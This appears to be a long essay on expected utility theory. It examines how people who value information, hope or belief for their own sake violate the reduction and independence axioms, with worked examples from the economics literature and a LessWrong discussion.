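Economists had reached this result decades earlier, mostly by thinking about people who must decide how much to spend before they know what they will earn. *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, a three-page note by Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), discusses how the timing of such decisions affects the choice of lotteries. *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility* (Rossman and Selden, 1978) lists papers by Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani among the studies of saving under uncertainty from the same period.

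In Ergin and Sarver's example, someone may get a promotion with a large raise some years from now. If she knew she would get it, she could start spending more at once, by saving less or borrowing. If she spends more without knowing, she risks being poor later.

Suppose she earns $50,000 this year and has an even chance of earning $50,000 or $100,000 next year. She can save or borrow without interest, and her utility is the logarithm of this year's spending plus the logarithm of next year's. If she knew the outcome, she would spend $75,000 each year with the promotion and $50,000 each year without it. Since she doesn't know, she does best to spend about $57,800 this year. The chance of promotion is as good to her as a guaranteed rise of about $20,100. If she could learn the outcome before spending anything, the same chance would be as good as a guaranteed rise of about $22,500.

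With the guaranteed rise of $20,100 she would spend about $60,000 this year, so her best plan differs between these two equally good prospects. If a coin decided between them and she learned the result only next year, she would therefore be worse off than with either one. An observer who knew only her possible incomes and their probabilities would see a violation of independence, although she has maximised expected utility over what she spends.

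The effect might account for some behaviour that looks like a failure of expected utility theory. Bordley (1988), in *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution*, derived a formula for the utility of small gambles when people must make spending decisions before they learn the outcome, and reported that it fits many observations by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. This explanation can't apply to laboratory gambles that are played out immediately, because people have no time to plan while they wait.

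Whether the need to plan explains the Allais choices may depend on how long the uncertainty lasts. In the version kilobug discusses, people choose first between a sure $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. They usually take the sure $24,000 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second, which kilobug attributes to the value of being certain. Benelliott answered that the certainty lasts only a few seconds and that there is nothing to decide in that time. In reply, kilobug said that descriptions of the paradox don't specify when the money arrives.

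Suppose the result arrives in a year, and that someone who values money linearly can meanwhile sign a contract that gains her g if she wins either prize and costs her k if she wins nothing. The contract can make her prefer the sure $24,000 only if g is more than $2,206 and g + k is more than $75,000. With g = $10,000 and k = $70,000, the sure prize is worth $34,000 to her and the risky one $33,853. In the second choice she would probably win nothing, so the contract is far too risky to sign, and she takes the 33% chance of the larger prize. This reproduces the Allais pattern without departing from expected utility, but g + k has to be more than three times the sure prize. Few people who answer the question can have had such a contract in mind.

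### Actions that nobody sees

The theory of induced preferences goes back to Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite both for the point that it generally matters when uncertainty resolves. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, still described non-linear induced preferences as a problem raised by Kreps and Porteus, and suggested resolving it with a theory of changing tastes.

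Ergin and Sarver express these models in one formula, in which the agent takes a *hidden action*, one that the modeller can't observe, before the lottery resolves. Their classification shows when one-stage independence holds. In the case they attribute to Kreps and Porteus, the hidden action changes how much is at stake but not how the agent ranks lotteries. For example, suppose someone is waiting to hear which of several jobs she will get. Training beforehand multiplies the value of any of them by x but lowers her utility by x²/2. If the expected value of the job is m, her best choice is x = m, which gives her m²/2. This is convex in m, so she would like to learn which job she will get before she trains, but she ranks lotteries by m alone and so satisfies the axiom. In Machina's more general case, the ranking can depend on the action. The child with the passport, for example, prefers a trip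 to a licence only if she has her papers.

The hidden action can be thinking. In another of Ergin and Sarver's examples, a student has to rank two schools before she knows whether her ranking will count. Suppose one school would suit her and give her a utility of 1, the other would give her 0, and the effort of working out which is which would lower her utility by 0.3. If her ranking is sure to count, thinking raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7. If there is a 50% chance that she will be sent to school a whatever she writes, thinking improves her expected outcome by only 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 she loses in effort, so she ranks the schools without thinking. This bears on an argument for independence that Machina set out in 1990, which holds that people should make the same choice whether it is certain to count or counts only if a coin lands heads. The student could reasonably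 name school a when her ranking might not count, yet think it over and pick b when it is certain to count.

Ergin and Sarver prove that any agent who prefers early resolution and satisfies their other axioms behaves as if she took some hidden action. In their example, someone who can neither save nor borrow still wants to hear about the promotion now. She may be choosing furniture to suit her future income or preparing herself mentally. We can't tell from her choices among lotteries whether she wants the information for its own sake or because she uses it.

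The same is true of the agent who dislikes not knowing which way up a coin has landed, and whose V is minus the entropy of her belief. Suppose a forecaster has to announce a probability before the coin is uncovered, and earns the logarithmic score of her announcement. She does best to announce what she believes, so her V is also minus entropy, and her ranking of belief states violates independence in the same way. For the forecaster, the violation disappears once the outcomes include what she announced. It came from describing her options incompletely, so it gives no reason to fault her or the axiom.

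However, planning can't explain everyone's preferences. V is convex for any agent who only wants to act well, so free information that changes nothing else can't make her worse off on average. A patient who turns down a free and painless test because she would rather keep hoping must therefore have some other motive. And if the person who dislikes not knowing has no forecast to make and nothing to prepare, we can't add an action to the description of her outcomes, only the belief itself.

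## Which axiom fails when a belief is valued for itself?

If an agent wants to know, or wants not to know, the answer to a question that has no bearing on anything she could do, she must value the belief itself. Such an agent may or may not violate one-stage independence, but she nearly always violates the reduction axiom, which the usual argument for independence assumes.

### Two assumptions behind one axiom

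The prizes of a *two-stage lottery* are tickets for other lotteries. In a medical test, for example, the first draw is the test result, which gives the patient a new belief state, and the second is the truth about her health, which may come out years later or never. As before, reduction means that only the final probabilities matter. *Two-stage independence* says that replacing one of the tickets with a preferred one improves the whole lottery. Some economists call this compound independence, and others recursivity.

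According to *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990), reduction, two-stage independence and continuity together imply expected utility theory. The first two are enough to imply one-stage independence. Suppose you prefer A to B. By two-stage independence, you prefer a lottery that gives you a ticket for A with probability p and a ticket for C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. By reduction, the first lottery is as good as pA + (1−p)C and the second is as good as pB + (1−p)C. So you prefer the first mixture to the second, as one-stage independence requires. An agent who violates one-stage independence must therefore violate reduction or two-stage independence.

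Neither axiom has this effect alone. Segal finds that each is compatible with every possible ranking of one-stage lotteries, including that of someone who makes the common Allais choices. She can satisfy reduction by multiplying out all the probabilities before ranking the lotteries. Or she can satisfy two-stage independence by replacing each ticket with the sum of money she finds equally good and ranking the result as a single draw. She then prefers an 11% chance of a ticket for a sure million to an 11% chance of a ticket for the riskier gamble, because she prefers the first ticket, but she prefers the riskier option when the same final probabilities come in a single draw. Segal thinks people are closer to this second type, since the evidence suggests that they obey two-stage independence but do not always obey reduction.

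In Machina's argument for independence, a coin decides whether your choice between A and B will count. This supports only two-stage independence, because it relies on what you would choose if the coin landed heads. We also need reduction to reach a conclusion about single draws. Chew and Epstein note more generally that the formal axioms of independence and reduction do not refer to time, although verbal explanations of them often describe a sequence of events.

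A Bayesian who satisfies reduction is indifferent to information she can't use. A signal is a two-stage lottery over belief states that average to the prior, so reduction makes every such signal exactly as good as no signal. Someone who pays for a test that can't affect what she does, or pays to avoid one, violates reduction. This doesn't settle whether she also violates either form of independence.

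### Hope

Suppose a woman values only her hope of being healthy, and her value for a belief state is V(p) = √p, where p is her probability of being healthy. At p = 0.5, her hope is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.707. A perfect test would leave her at p = 1 or p = 0 with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 on average, so she refuses it. She minds the imperfect test for the disease gene less, at a value of 0.659, because she would learn less from it.

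She satisfies two-stage independence, because a signal is worth the average of √p over the beliefs it may produce, and replacing any of these beliefs with a more hopeful one raises that average. She also satisfies one-stage independence. If she is never going to learn the truth, she prefers a higher p, which is enough for the axiom when there are only two hidden states. If she is going to learn the truth at once, her prospects are worth p, which ranks them in the same order. She violates only reduction, because a 50% chance of health is worth 0.707 to her if she never learns the truth and 0.5 if she learns it at once.

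The converse of Segal's result is therefore false. Violating one-stage independence implies violating reduction or two-stage independence, but this woman violates reduction while satisfying both forms of independence. If the person who dislikes not knowing which way up a coin has landed values signals at minus the average entropy, she satisfies two-stage independence but violates reduction and one-stage independence.

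With the square root, the woman values the test at even odds as much as keeping a belief of 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5. To avoid the test, she would accept a fall in her actual chance of health from 50% to anything above 25%. Hardly anyone would make that trade, because people care about being healthy as well as feeling hopeful. Caring about both makes the trade less extreme, but reduction still fails.

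### When the truth comes out

If the truth is going to come out eventually, the woman's choice is only about when to learn it. The standard model of such choices comes from Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*. They let an agent distinguish between lotteries according to when the uncertainty resolves, even if the payoffs and their probabilities are the same. With two dates and payoffs only at the end, the model values a two-stage lottery at

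Σ qᵢ φ(Σ pᵢ(x)u(x)).

Here qᵢ is the probability of reaching the i-th belief state at the first date, and pᵢ(x) is the probability of outcome x in that belief state. The inner sum is ordinary expected utility over what remains uncertain. The increasing function φ converts this sum into a value as seen from the first date. If φ is linear, the dates make no difference and reduction holds. The agent prefers to learn early if φ is convex and late if it is concave. The hopeful woman fits the model with u = 1 for health, u = 0 for illness and φ the square root, provided she expects to learn the truth at the second date.

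The model keeps independence at each date. Suppose the outcomes are health, a mild illness and a severe illness, with u equal to 1, 0.49 and 0, and φ is still the square root. If everything resolves late, an even chance of health or severe illness is worth √0.5 = 0.707 and the mild illness for certain is worth √0.49 = 0.7, so she prefers the gamble. If everything resolves early, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the mild illness is still worth 0.7, so she prefers the illness. Among late lotteries she maximises the expected value of u, and among early ones she maximises the expected value of φ(u). Each ranking satisfies one-stage independence, but no single utility function on outcomes represents both. Kreps and Porteus describe their result as choice behaviour that a single cardinal utility function on payoffs can't represent.

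The model keeps so much of independence that it can't describe the person with the coin under the cup. She finds being certain of heads as good as being certain of tails, so both outcomes have the same u. The inner sum is then the same at every belief, so the model implies that fifty-fifty is as good as certainty.

### Feelings while waiting

To describe her, we need a theory in which the feeling at the first date can depend on the probabilities in any way. Caplin and Leahy provide one by applying expected utility to feelings as well as to outcomes. In the words of an earlier version, the prizes include "feelings about living with uncertainty". In a simple case, where feelings and outcomes add up, a two-stage lottery is worth

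Σ qᵢ [a(pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ(x)u(x)].

The first term, a(pᵢ), is the value of living with belief pᵢ until the agent learns the truth, and the second is the expected utility of what happens then. The function a can be minus entropy for someone who hates uncertainty, or it can fall with the square root of the chance of a severe illness, as in the earlier example of dread. In both cases the agent violates one-stage independence when she compares belief states she has to live with. She still satisfies two-stage independence, because a better belief state in any branch raises the sum.

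This formula also makes the hopeful woman more believable. Let health be worth 1 to her and hope be worth h√p. At even odds, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.707h and learning the truth is worth 0.5 + 0.5h, so she still refuses the test whenever h is positive. But she would no longer accept a 25% chance of health to avoid it. The lowest chance she would accept is 38% if h = 1 and 48% if h = 0.1. She violates reduction in both cases, but with h = 0.1 she would give up only about two percentage points of her chance of being healthy to avoid the test.

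The dates also matter because the agent may not want to carry out her original plan once the waiting is over. By then the feeling is in the past and can no longer influence her choice. Caplin and Leahy note that anticipatory feelings can make an agent inconsistent over time in this way.

With only one intermediate date, a feeling depends on one belief. People who wait for years hold a series of beliefs, and may prefer a long hopeful period followed by bad news to the same bad news at once. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer model this by letting the agent choose among random paths of belief. At each moment, her utility depends on her current consumption and her current belief about the final prize, so the length of time she spends hoping affects her total utility.

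### When the news she didn't get matters

The models so far average the values of the belief states that a signal may produce. This requires a stronger assumption than two-stage independence, namely that the value of reaching a belief doesn't depend at all on which other beliefs were possible. But the same news can relieve someone who feared worse and disappoint someone who expected better.

*Intrinsic Preference for Information* (1998), by the economists Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak, drops both this assumption and two-stage independence. The paper compares a signal, which spreads your possible beliefs around the prior, to a risky investment, which spreads your possible wealth around its mean. Someone who likes information for its own sake enjoys the spread in beliefs, just as someone who likes risk enjoys the spread in wealth. The paper also extends the convexity test for liking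 every signal to agents who don't average V over their possible beliefs.

Let W be any smooth way of valuing two-stage lotteries. If we change the probabilities of the belief states slightly, from q to q′, the change in W is approximately

Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) ψ(pᵢ).

The function ψ, a Gateaux derivative, gives the local value of each belief state. It serves as V for small changes from a given two-stage lottery, but it may differ between starting lotteries. The agent always likes information if and only if ψ is convex at every starting lottery.

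Suppose a woman enjoys being surprised, and values a signal at the average of her possible beliefs plus k times their variance. If the average is m, then ψ(p) = p + k(p² − 2mp), which is convex for any positive k, so she likes all information. Let k = 1. A perfect test with a 90% chance of showing that she is healthy is worth 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 to her. Now suppose that bad news would still leave her a 10% chance of being healthy, and nothing else changes. Her overall chance of health rises to 91%, but the test is worth only 0.983, because bad news would change her belief less. Without a test, she would rather believe she had a 10% chance of being healthy than no chance. Replacing a belief with one she prefers has therefore lowered the value of the test, which violates two-stage independence.

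Few people would give up a real chance of health for a bigger surprise, so a milder taste for surprise is more plausible. If k is at most ½, a better belief in any branch never makes this woman worse off. She therefore satisfies two-stage independence, but she still doesn't maximise the average of any V. *Intrinsic Preference for Information* also reports an example of an agent who satisfies two-stage independence and likes information but doesn't satisfy expected utility.

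We can therefore infer little about the axioms other than reduction from an agent's taste for information. Grant, Kajii and Polak's companion paper, *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a dynamically consistent agent always to prefer a more informative signal. Those conditions don't imply two-stage independence, reduction or one-stage independence.

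### All at once or bit by bit

An agent can also care whether news comes all at once or in pieces. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) gives the example of a student who wants to know her exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait than hear the mark for each question separately. To isolate the preference for hearing everything at once, he assumes *time neutrality*, which means that the agent doesn't care when the uncertainty resolves as long as it resolves all at once. The hopeful woman fails this condition because she would rather learn everything later than learn everything now.

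Dillenberger keeps two-stage independence. If an agent satisfies it and finds each lottery as good as some sure sum, reduction can fail only if time neutrality or one-stage independence fails. To see why, suppose that both hold, and take any two-stage lottery. Two-stage independence lets us replace each ticket with an equally good sure sum. All the uncertainty now resolves at the first date, and time neutrality lets us move it to the second. One-stage independence then lets us put the original tickets back in place of the sure sums. The result is the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, and no step has changed the value, so reduction holds. Kreps and Porteus give up time neutrality, and Dillenberger gives up one-stage independence.

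He replaces one-stage independence with a weaker condition called *negative certainty independence*. If you prefer a lottery to a sure sum, you must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. If you prefer the sure sum, the condition allows mixing to reverse your preference. You may therefore choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Certainty adds to the appeal of the $3,000 in the first choice, and mixing removes that certainty.

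The agent evaluates a two-stage lottery from the end. She replaces each ticket p with c(p), the sure sum that she finds equally good, and then applies the same function V to the lottery over these sums:

V(Σ P(p)δ_c(p)),

where P(p) is the probability of getting ticket p and δ_c(p) stands for the sum c(p) for certain. The formula is Segal's.

The economist Faruk Gul's model of disappointment provides a suitable V. Suppose an agent gives double weight to any outcome that is worse than the lottery as a whole, and otherwise values money linearly. A chance p of $100 is then worth 100p/(2−p) dollars, so an even chance is worth $33.33. Now suppose that she first hears a rumour that changes her chance to either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. These tickets are worth $14.29 and $60. An even chance of one or the other is worth

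(0.5 × 60 + 2 × 0.5 × 14.29) / 1.5 = $29.52.

The rumour costs her almost $4 because she can be disappointed by it and again by the outcome, and each disappointment counts double. She would pay nothing to hear the whole truth early, but she would pay to avoid hearing part of it. The same V also gives the common Allais-type choices. She prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $2,667 to her, but she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $444, to a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $429.

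Dillenberger proves that, given his other axioms, an agent satisfies negative certainty independence exactly when she always finds a two-stage lottery at least as good if it resolves in a single stage. The proof that the axiom implies this preference is short. The lottery over the sure sums c(p) has the same value as the two-stage lottery. Each ticket is as good as its sure sum, so by negative certainty independence, replacing a sum with its ticket never makes the mixture worse. Replacing every sum gives the single-stage lottery, which must therefore be at least as good as the two-stage lottery. Behaviour that economists have often observed in simple choices about money thus predicts an aversion to partial news, for which they have much less evidence.

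The prediction becomes hard to believe when there are many stages. For a broad class of these preferences, any lottery can be split into enough stages to make its value arbitrarily close to that of getting the worst prize for certain. A patient who got a slightly informative blood count every morning would be almost as badly off as one who had already heard the worst. People presumably don't re-evaluate their whole future at each piece of news, so the model probably applies better to a few large announcements than to frequent small ones.

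An institution sometimes chooses how many stages a lottery has. Universities allocate dormitory rooms by lottery, and employers allocate shifts that way too. Dillenberger and Segal (2021) study allocation among people who don't reduce compound lotteries, and propose a procedure that such people would, under certain conditions, prefer to two popular ones.

### Never finding out

The models of timing assume that a person eventually learns the truth. Alaoui considers someone who may never learn it. He points out that a parent can want to know whether he himself has Huntington's disease, an incurable illness that usually begins in middle age, and still not want a prenatal test for his child. The parent will find out about himself anyway, so his own test only changes when he learns. But if he refuses the prenatal test, he may die before he learns whether the child is affected.

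A lottery in this model gives the agent either an outcome z that she observes or an unresolved lottery f, whose outcome she never sees. She always sees the result of the first draw, so if she receives an unresolved lottery, she knows which one it is.

The first assumption is that an outcome that is sure to happen is worth the same whether or not the agent sees it. This leaves out the pleasure or pain of witnessing something, and it puts observed outcomes and unresolved lotteries on a single scale. Completeness, transitivity and continuity hold as usual. Alaoui then assumes independence for mixtures of any lotteries over the two kinds of prize, which includes two-stage independence. In the 2008 version of the paper, he justifies this by saying that both kinds are final prizes, even though one is a lottery. This justification is as good as the one for ordinary prizes, and it has the same weakness,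 since an agent may still mind which other prizes she could have drawn.

In the simple version of the model, one-stage independence also holds among unresolved lotteries. The value of a lottery is then

W = Σ qᵢ u(zᵢ) + Σ rⱼ u(v⁻¹(E v(fⱼ))),

where qᵢ is the probability of observing outcome zᵢ, rⱼ is the probability of getting the unresolved lottery fⱼ, and E v(fⱼ) is the expected value of v under fⱼ. The first sum is ordinary expected utility. For the second, the agent asks which sure outcome would be as good as the unresolved lottery, using v, and then values that outcome with u. Alaoui at first called the attitude that v describes "caution", because an agent who never sees the result is not strictly taking a risk.

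Suppose a donor gives a charity a ticket with an even chance of paying $1,000 or nothing. She uses u(z) = √z to value amounts she will hear about and v(z) = z for those she won't. If she will never hear the result, the ticket is as good to her as a sure $500 for the charity. If she will hear it, the ticket's expected utility is ½√1,000 ≈ 15.8, the same as that of a sure $250. She would therefore choose the ticket over a sure $400 if she could avoid hearing the result, and the $400 if she couldn't.

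The agent prefers to remain in doubt when u is more concave than v, that is, when u = λ(v) for some concave function λ. A lottery f is worth λ(E v(f)) to her if she never observes the result and E λ(v(f)) if she does. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second when λ is concave. If λ is convex, she prefers to find out, and if it is a straight line, she doesn't care. For both the donor and the hopeful woman, λ is the square root. In this simple form, the formula is essentially that of Kreps and Porteus, except that the alternative to learning the result now is never learning it, rather than learning it later. With more dates, an agent in Alaoui's model may want to destroy evidence today because she expects to be curious tomorrow, a preference that Kreps and Porteus's model does not allow.

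A worker can also benefit from remaining unsure of his ability. In a numerical example from the paper, a worker's ability t is either 1 or 0 with equal probability, and he never observes it directly. He chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs him nothing. If t = 1 he earns 100 with probability e, and if t = 0 he earns nothing. His self-image has u = a√t and v = t, so being sure that he has the ability is worth a. He learns nothing about his ability if he makes no effort, but if he makes a full effort he learns from the result whether he has it. Effort therefore raises his expected earnings, which are 50e, but reduces his average self-image.

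The man's best effort is about 0.92 if a is 100, 0.60 if a is 500 and 0.30 if a is 1,000. If a is above about 1,650, he makes no effort. He never makes a full effort if a is positive, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so he gains a lot from even a small excuse for failure. Alaoui calls this a formal version of the "fear of failure". The man is a Bayesian throughout and never deceives himself. He violates reduction but does not violate any form of independence.

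The general version of the model relaxes one-stage independence for unresolved lotteries while keeping it for observed ones. Alaoui wants to allow for a donor who ranks three tickets for a charity, whose results she will never see, in this order:

1. an equal chance of $1,000, $400 or nothing;
2. an even chance of $1,000 or nothing;
3. $400 for certain.

The first ticket is a mixture of the other two, with weight 2/3 on the second and 1/3 on the third. If she prefers the second to the third, independence requires her to rank the mixture between them, but she ranks it above both. She may be optimistic about what she can't see, and so prefer the gambles to the sure sum, but also cautious, and so prefer the less risky gamble.

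To describe her, Alaoui replaces E v(f) with a *rank-dependent* formula, which reweights probabilities according to how good the outcomes are. With outcomes z₁ to zₘ in order from worst to best, it is

v(z₁) + Σ [v(zₕ) − v(zₕ₋₁)] w(p*ₕ),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the best and p*ₕ is the probability of getting zₕ or better. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If w(p) is greater than p, she gives extra weight to the better outcomes. For example, v(z) = √z and w(p) = p^0.6 give the three tickets values of 0.686, 0.660 and 0.632, as fractions of the value of a sure $1,000, which is the order she wants.

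The weights give the agent another reason to prefer doubt. If u and v are identical, she always prefers doubt exactly when w(p) is never below p and is above it somewhere. She then avoids the truth because she is optimistic about what she doesn't see. But Alaoui also proves that, if u and v are differentiable, an agent must have w(p) = p if she prefers doubt everywhere and dislikes any increase in an unresolved lottery's spread that leaves its mean unchanged. One-stage independence then holds for unresolved lotteries, although Alaoui didn't assume it. Her preference for doubt can only come from u being more concave than v, and reduction is the only one of the three axioms she violates.

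The table compares the models. "One-stage" refers to lotteries that resolve late or never, since these correspond to belief states the agent has to live with.

| Model | Reduction | Two-stage independence | One-stage independence | What the agent may care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Porteus | Dropped | Kept | Kept | When the truth comes out |
| Caplin and Leahy | Dropped | Kept | Not required | Feelings while waiting |
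| *Intrinsic Preference for Information* | Dropped | Dropped | Not required | Information, including news she might have had |
| Dillenberger | Dropped, but time neutrality kept | Kept | Weakened | Whether news comes all at once |
| Alaoui, simple version | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Whether she ever finds out |
| Alaoui, general version | Dropped | Kept | Weakened | The same, with optimism about what she can't see |

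## Can the belief be counted as part of the outcome?

The person who dislikes not knowing how a coin has landed violates one-stage independence only if "heads" counts as the same outcome whether or not she knows about it. A modeller could instead treat "heads, and she is sure of it" and "heads, and she has no idea" as two outcomes. Her dislike would then be a preference for one outcome over another, which the axiom allows.

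This is *redescription*, which removes an apparent violation of an axiom by describing the outcomes more finely. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) treat it as a defensive strategy against counterexamples such as the Allais choices. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that the philosopher Richard Bradley by and large endorses it. For agents who value beliefs, the argument runs as follows:

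1. An outcome is a complete history of what happens to the agent.
2. A history includes what the agent believed and felt.
3. Two gambles that give her different beliefs while she waits therefore have different outcomes, even if the prizes are the same.
4. Independence only compares gambles built from the same outcomes, so a preference that changes with her beliefs doesn't violate it.

The first premise comes up repeatedly in the comments on *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*. Nisan argued that outcomes are whole histories for any agent who lives through time, so a trip that follows weeks of uncertainty is a different outcome from the same trip known in advance. Benelliott compared kilobug's objection to trying to refute transitivity with three tennis players, each of whom beats one of the others and loses to the third. Nobody claimed that "beats" was transitive,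 and likewise nobody claimed independence for "a trip to Ecuador", which leaves open much of what will happen to the traveller.

In kilobug's examples, the missing detail was an action, such as paying for a passport. The second premise adds states of mind, and one commenter objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework excludes them. On this view, the agent's own beliefs can't be part of the outcome, so the agent is a kind of "Cartesian dualist" whose mind is outside the world it cares about. Another commenter asked whether the beliefs of one's loved ones could count. Presumably they can, since you might pay for a scan just to stop your mother worrying, and it would be strange if you could care about her worry but not your own. The first commenter then raised what seems to be the right question: which parts of its internal state can an agent have preferences over while still leaving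 an interesting theorem about rationality?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, urges people to give up the axiom. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defends the common Allais choices in the familiar way, by counting winning nothing with extra disappointment as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

The disappointment has to be severe, though. Suppose winning nothing without disappointment is worth 0, winning a million dollars is worth 1, and winning five million is worth 1.2. The common choices then require the disappointment to be worse than −1, so it must be more bad than a million dollars is good. If five million is worth 1.5, the disappointment must be worse than −4.

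Another commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns how much it received. She can't be disappointed, so if people still made the Allais choices, disappointment couldn't be the reason. One reader reported that they would still make them. The charity's greater need for its first million, which came up in the discussion, can't explain this, because no assignment of utilities to sums of money produces the Allais pattern. A defender of the axiom could still say that the donor likes being sure that she has helped. She can have that belief without ever learning the result, so redescribing outcomes in terms of beliefs covers more cases than redescribing them in terms of disappointment, and is harder to refute.

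### The parent's coin

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related problem in 1967, and Machina (1989) returned to it in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In one version, a parent has a car to give to one of two children, Ann and Ben. She thinks it equally good for either to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. If the two gifts are equally good, independence requires any mixture of them to be equally good too. She prefers the mixture to either certainty, which is the opposite of what the person with the covered coin prefers.

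Redescription handles this easily. If you care how the choice was made, the outcome should include that. Suppose the car is worth 1 whoever gets it, and a fair procedure adds f. Then picking Ann or Ben is worth 1, and the toss is worth 1 + f. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Benja Fallenstein gave this answer in a 2012 defence of expected utility.

The essay also discusses a defence by the LessWrong user Academian that doesn't add beliefs to the outcomes. On this reading, indifference between the toss and a direct gift means only that the parent wouldn't give up any chance of something important to have the toss. She may still prefer the toss in a weaker sense. The essay objects that this can excuse only small violations, but even small ones are a problem. If f is 0.01, the parent would accept a risk of almost 1% that neither child gets the car in order to toss for it. Academian's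 reading fits only a parent who would accept no such risk. It doesn't fit people who hate uncertainty or who would give up part of their chance of health to keep hoping.

Unlike the person with the covered coin, the parent values a draw even when everyone sees its result. If such a draw decides whether Ann or Ben gets the car, the parent prefers it to giving the car directly to either child, because it is the fair toss she wants. The person who dislikes uncertainty gains nothing from a draw she can see, because it leaves her as certain as she would be without it. Her current belief is enough to describe what she cares about. The parent cares about a chance that the losing child used to have, so a description of her outcomes has to include how they came about.

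### If anything may be written in

If we can redescribe outcomes without limit, we can make any ranking of lotteries fit expected utility theory, even a ranking by the colour of the tickets. If a function V represents the ranking, we can label each outcome with the lottery it came from and give every outcome of lottery L the utility V(L), whatever the prize. The expected utility of L is then also V(L), so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the original ranking.

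Kilobug's worry that complete descriptions make every outcome unique is the same problem. If you choose a laptop over a trip to Iceland, you get a laptop together with the knowledge that you chose between those two things. If you win a laptop in a gamble, you get it with the knowledge that you chose between two gambles. No outcome of the first choice is also an outcome of the second, so independence, which relates the two choices, can't be stated.

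In the thread's example, someone prefers an apple to an orange. Independence requires her to still prefer the apple when each option carries the same risk of getting cholera instead of the fruit. But kilobug pointed out that she would then eat the apple knowing she had nearly caught cholera, which might spoil it if a friend who loved apples had died of the disease.

Benelliott accepted this and compared the axiom to geometry. No desk has a perfectly straight edge, but we can usually treat the edge as a straight line. Similarly, the memory of what else you might have got usually matters much less than what you did get, so we can treat the two apples as the same outcome. This is a good answer for apples, but it doesn't help with someone who hates uncertainty, because she cares most about the detail it neglects.

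*On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two versions of the axiom. In the abstract version, outcomes may include anything, so the axiom holds by definition but can't be used to show that anyone has chosen badly. In the applied version, outcomes are things like money, lives saved or years lived. This version does rule out some choices, but people violate it. The essay's criticism is fair when someone defends the abstract version under challenge and then gives advice based on the applied one. But many descriptions of outcomes lie between these extremes, including one that adds only the agent's beliefs to the tangible outcomes. Whether we may stop there depends on what justifies adding a detail to the description.

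John Broome proposed a rule for this in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains the rule through Broome's example of Maurice, which concerns transitivity but applies equally to independence. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences run in a circle. But he says that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering and respectable if he has only turned down Rome. If we count staying at home in these two cases as different outcomes, the circle disappears.

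Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the fear of looking like a coward is no reason to prefer anything, then staying at home is always the same outcome for Maurice, and his preferences are irrational. Broome also suggests an alternative rule that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires the agent to be indifferent between them when there is no good reason to prefer one.

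Most of the agents in question would pass Broome's test. A month of dread is worse than a calm month, whatever the truth turns out to be, so it is rational to prefer being healthy after a calm month to being healthy after a month of dread. The same reasoning applies to relief and curiosity, and to accuracy if true beliefs are worth having. It is less convincing for someone who wants her probability to be 61% rather than 60%, although she feels no different and doesn't care whether she is right. She would need to give a reason. The test therefore allows most people who value their beliefs to count them as part of the outcome, but applying it requires a view about what is worth caring about, which the axiom doesn't supply.

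That is hard to accept for anyone who follows David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome discusses this position in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009, first published in 1993). A moderate Humean holds that only patterns of preference, such as Maurice's circle, can be irrational. She can't accept Broome's rule, because it sometimes requires indifference between two particular outcomes. But without some such rule, any pattern can be made to satisfy the axioms by redescribing the outcomes. Broome concludes that she has to either become an extreme Humean, who allows any pattern, or stop being a Humean.

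The philosopher James Dreier replied in 1996 that we can ask Maurice what he cares about without deciding whether he ought to care about it. As Mamou reports the proposal, we ask Maurice to imagine staying at home after turning down only Rome, and to choose between that and going mountaineering. If he would stay at home, he really distinguishes the two ways of staying there. If he merely failed to notice the circle, or doesn't care about the distinction, his preferences are irrational by his own standards.

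Mamou objects that this question can give the wrong answer. In Mamou's example, Mauricette has the same circle of preferences, but for a different reason. Visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, whatever else was on offer, so she fails a test that asks about staying at home. In her case, the outcome that should be split is visiting Rome, according to whether she could have stayed at home. We could ask about every such distinction, but then people would have to make a great many comparisons between options they could never face. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that a description captures whatever is relevant to the agent, and we need a separate theory to say which descriptions are legitimate.

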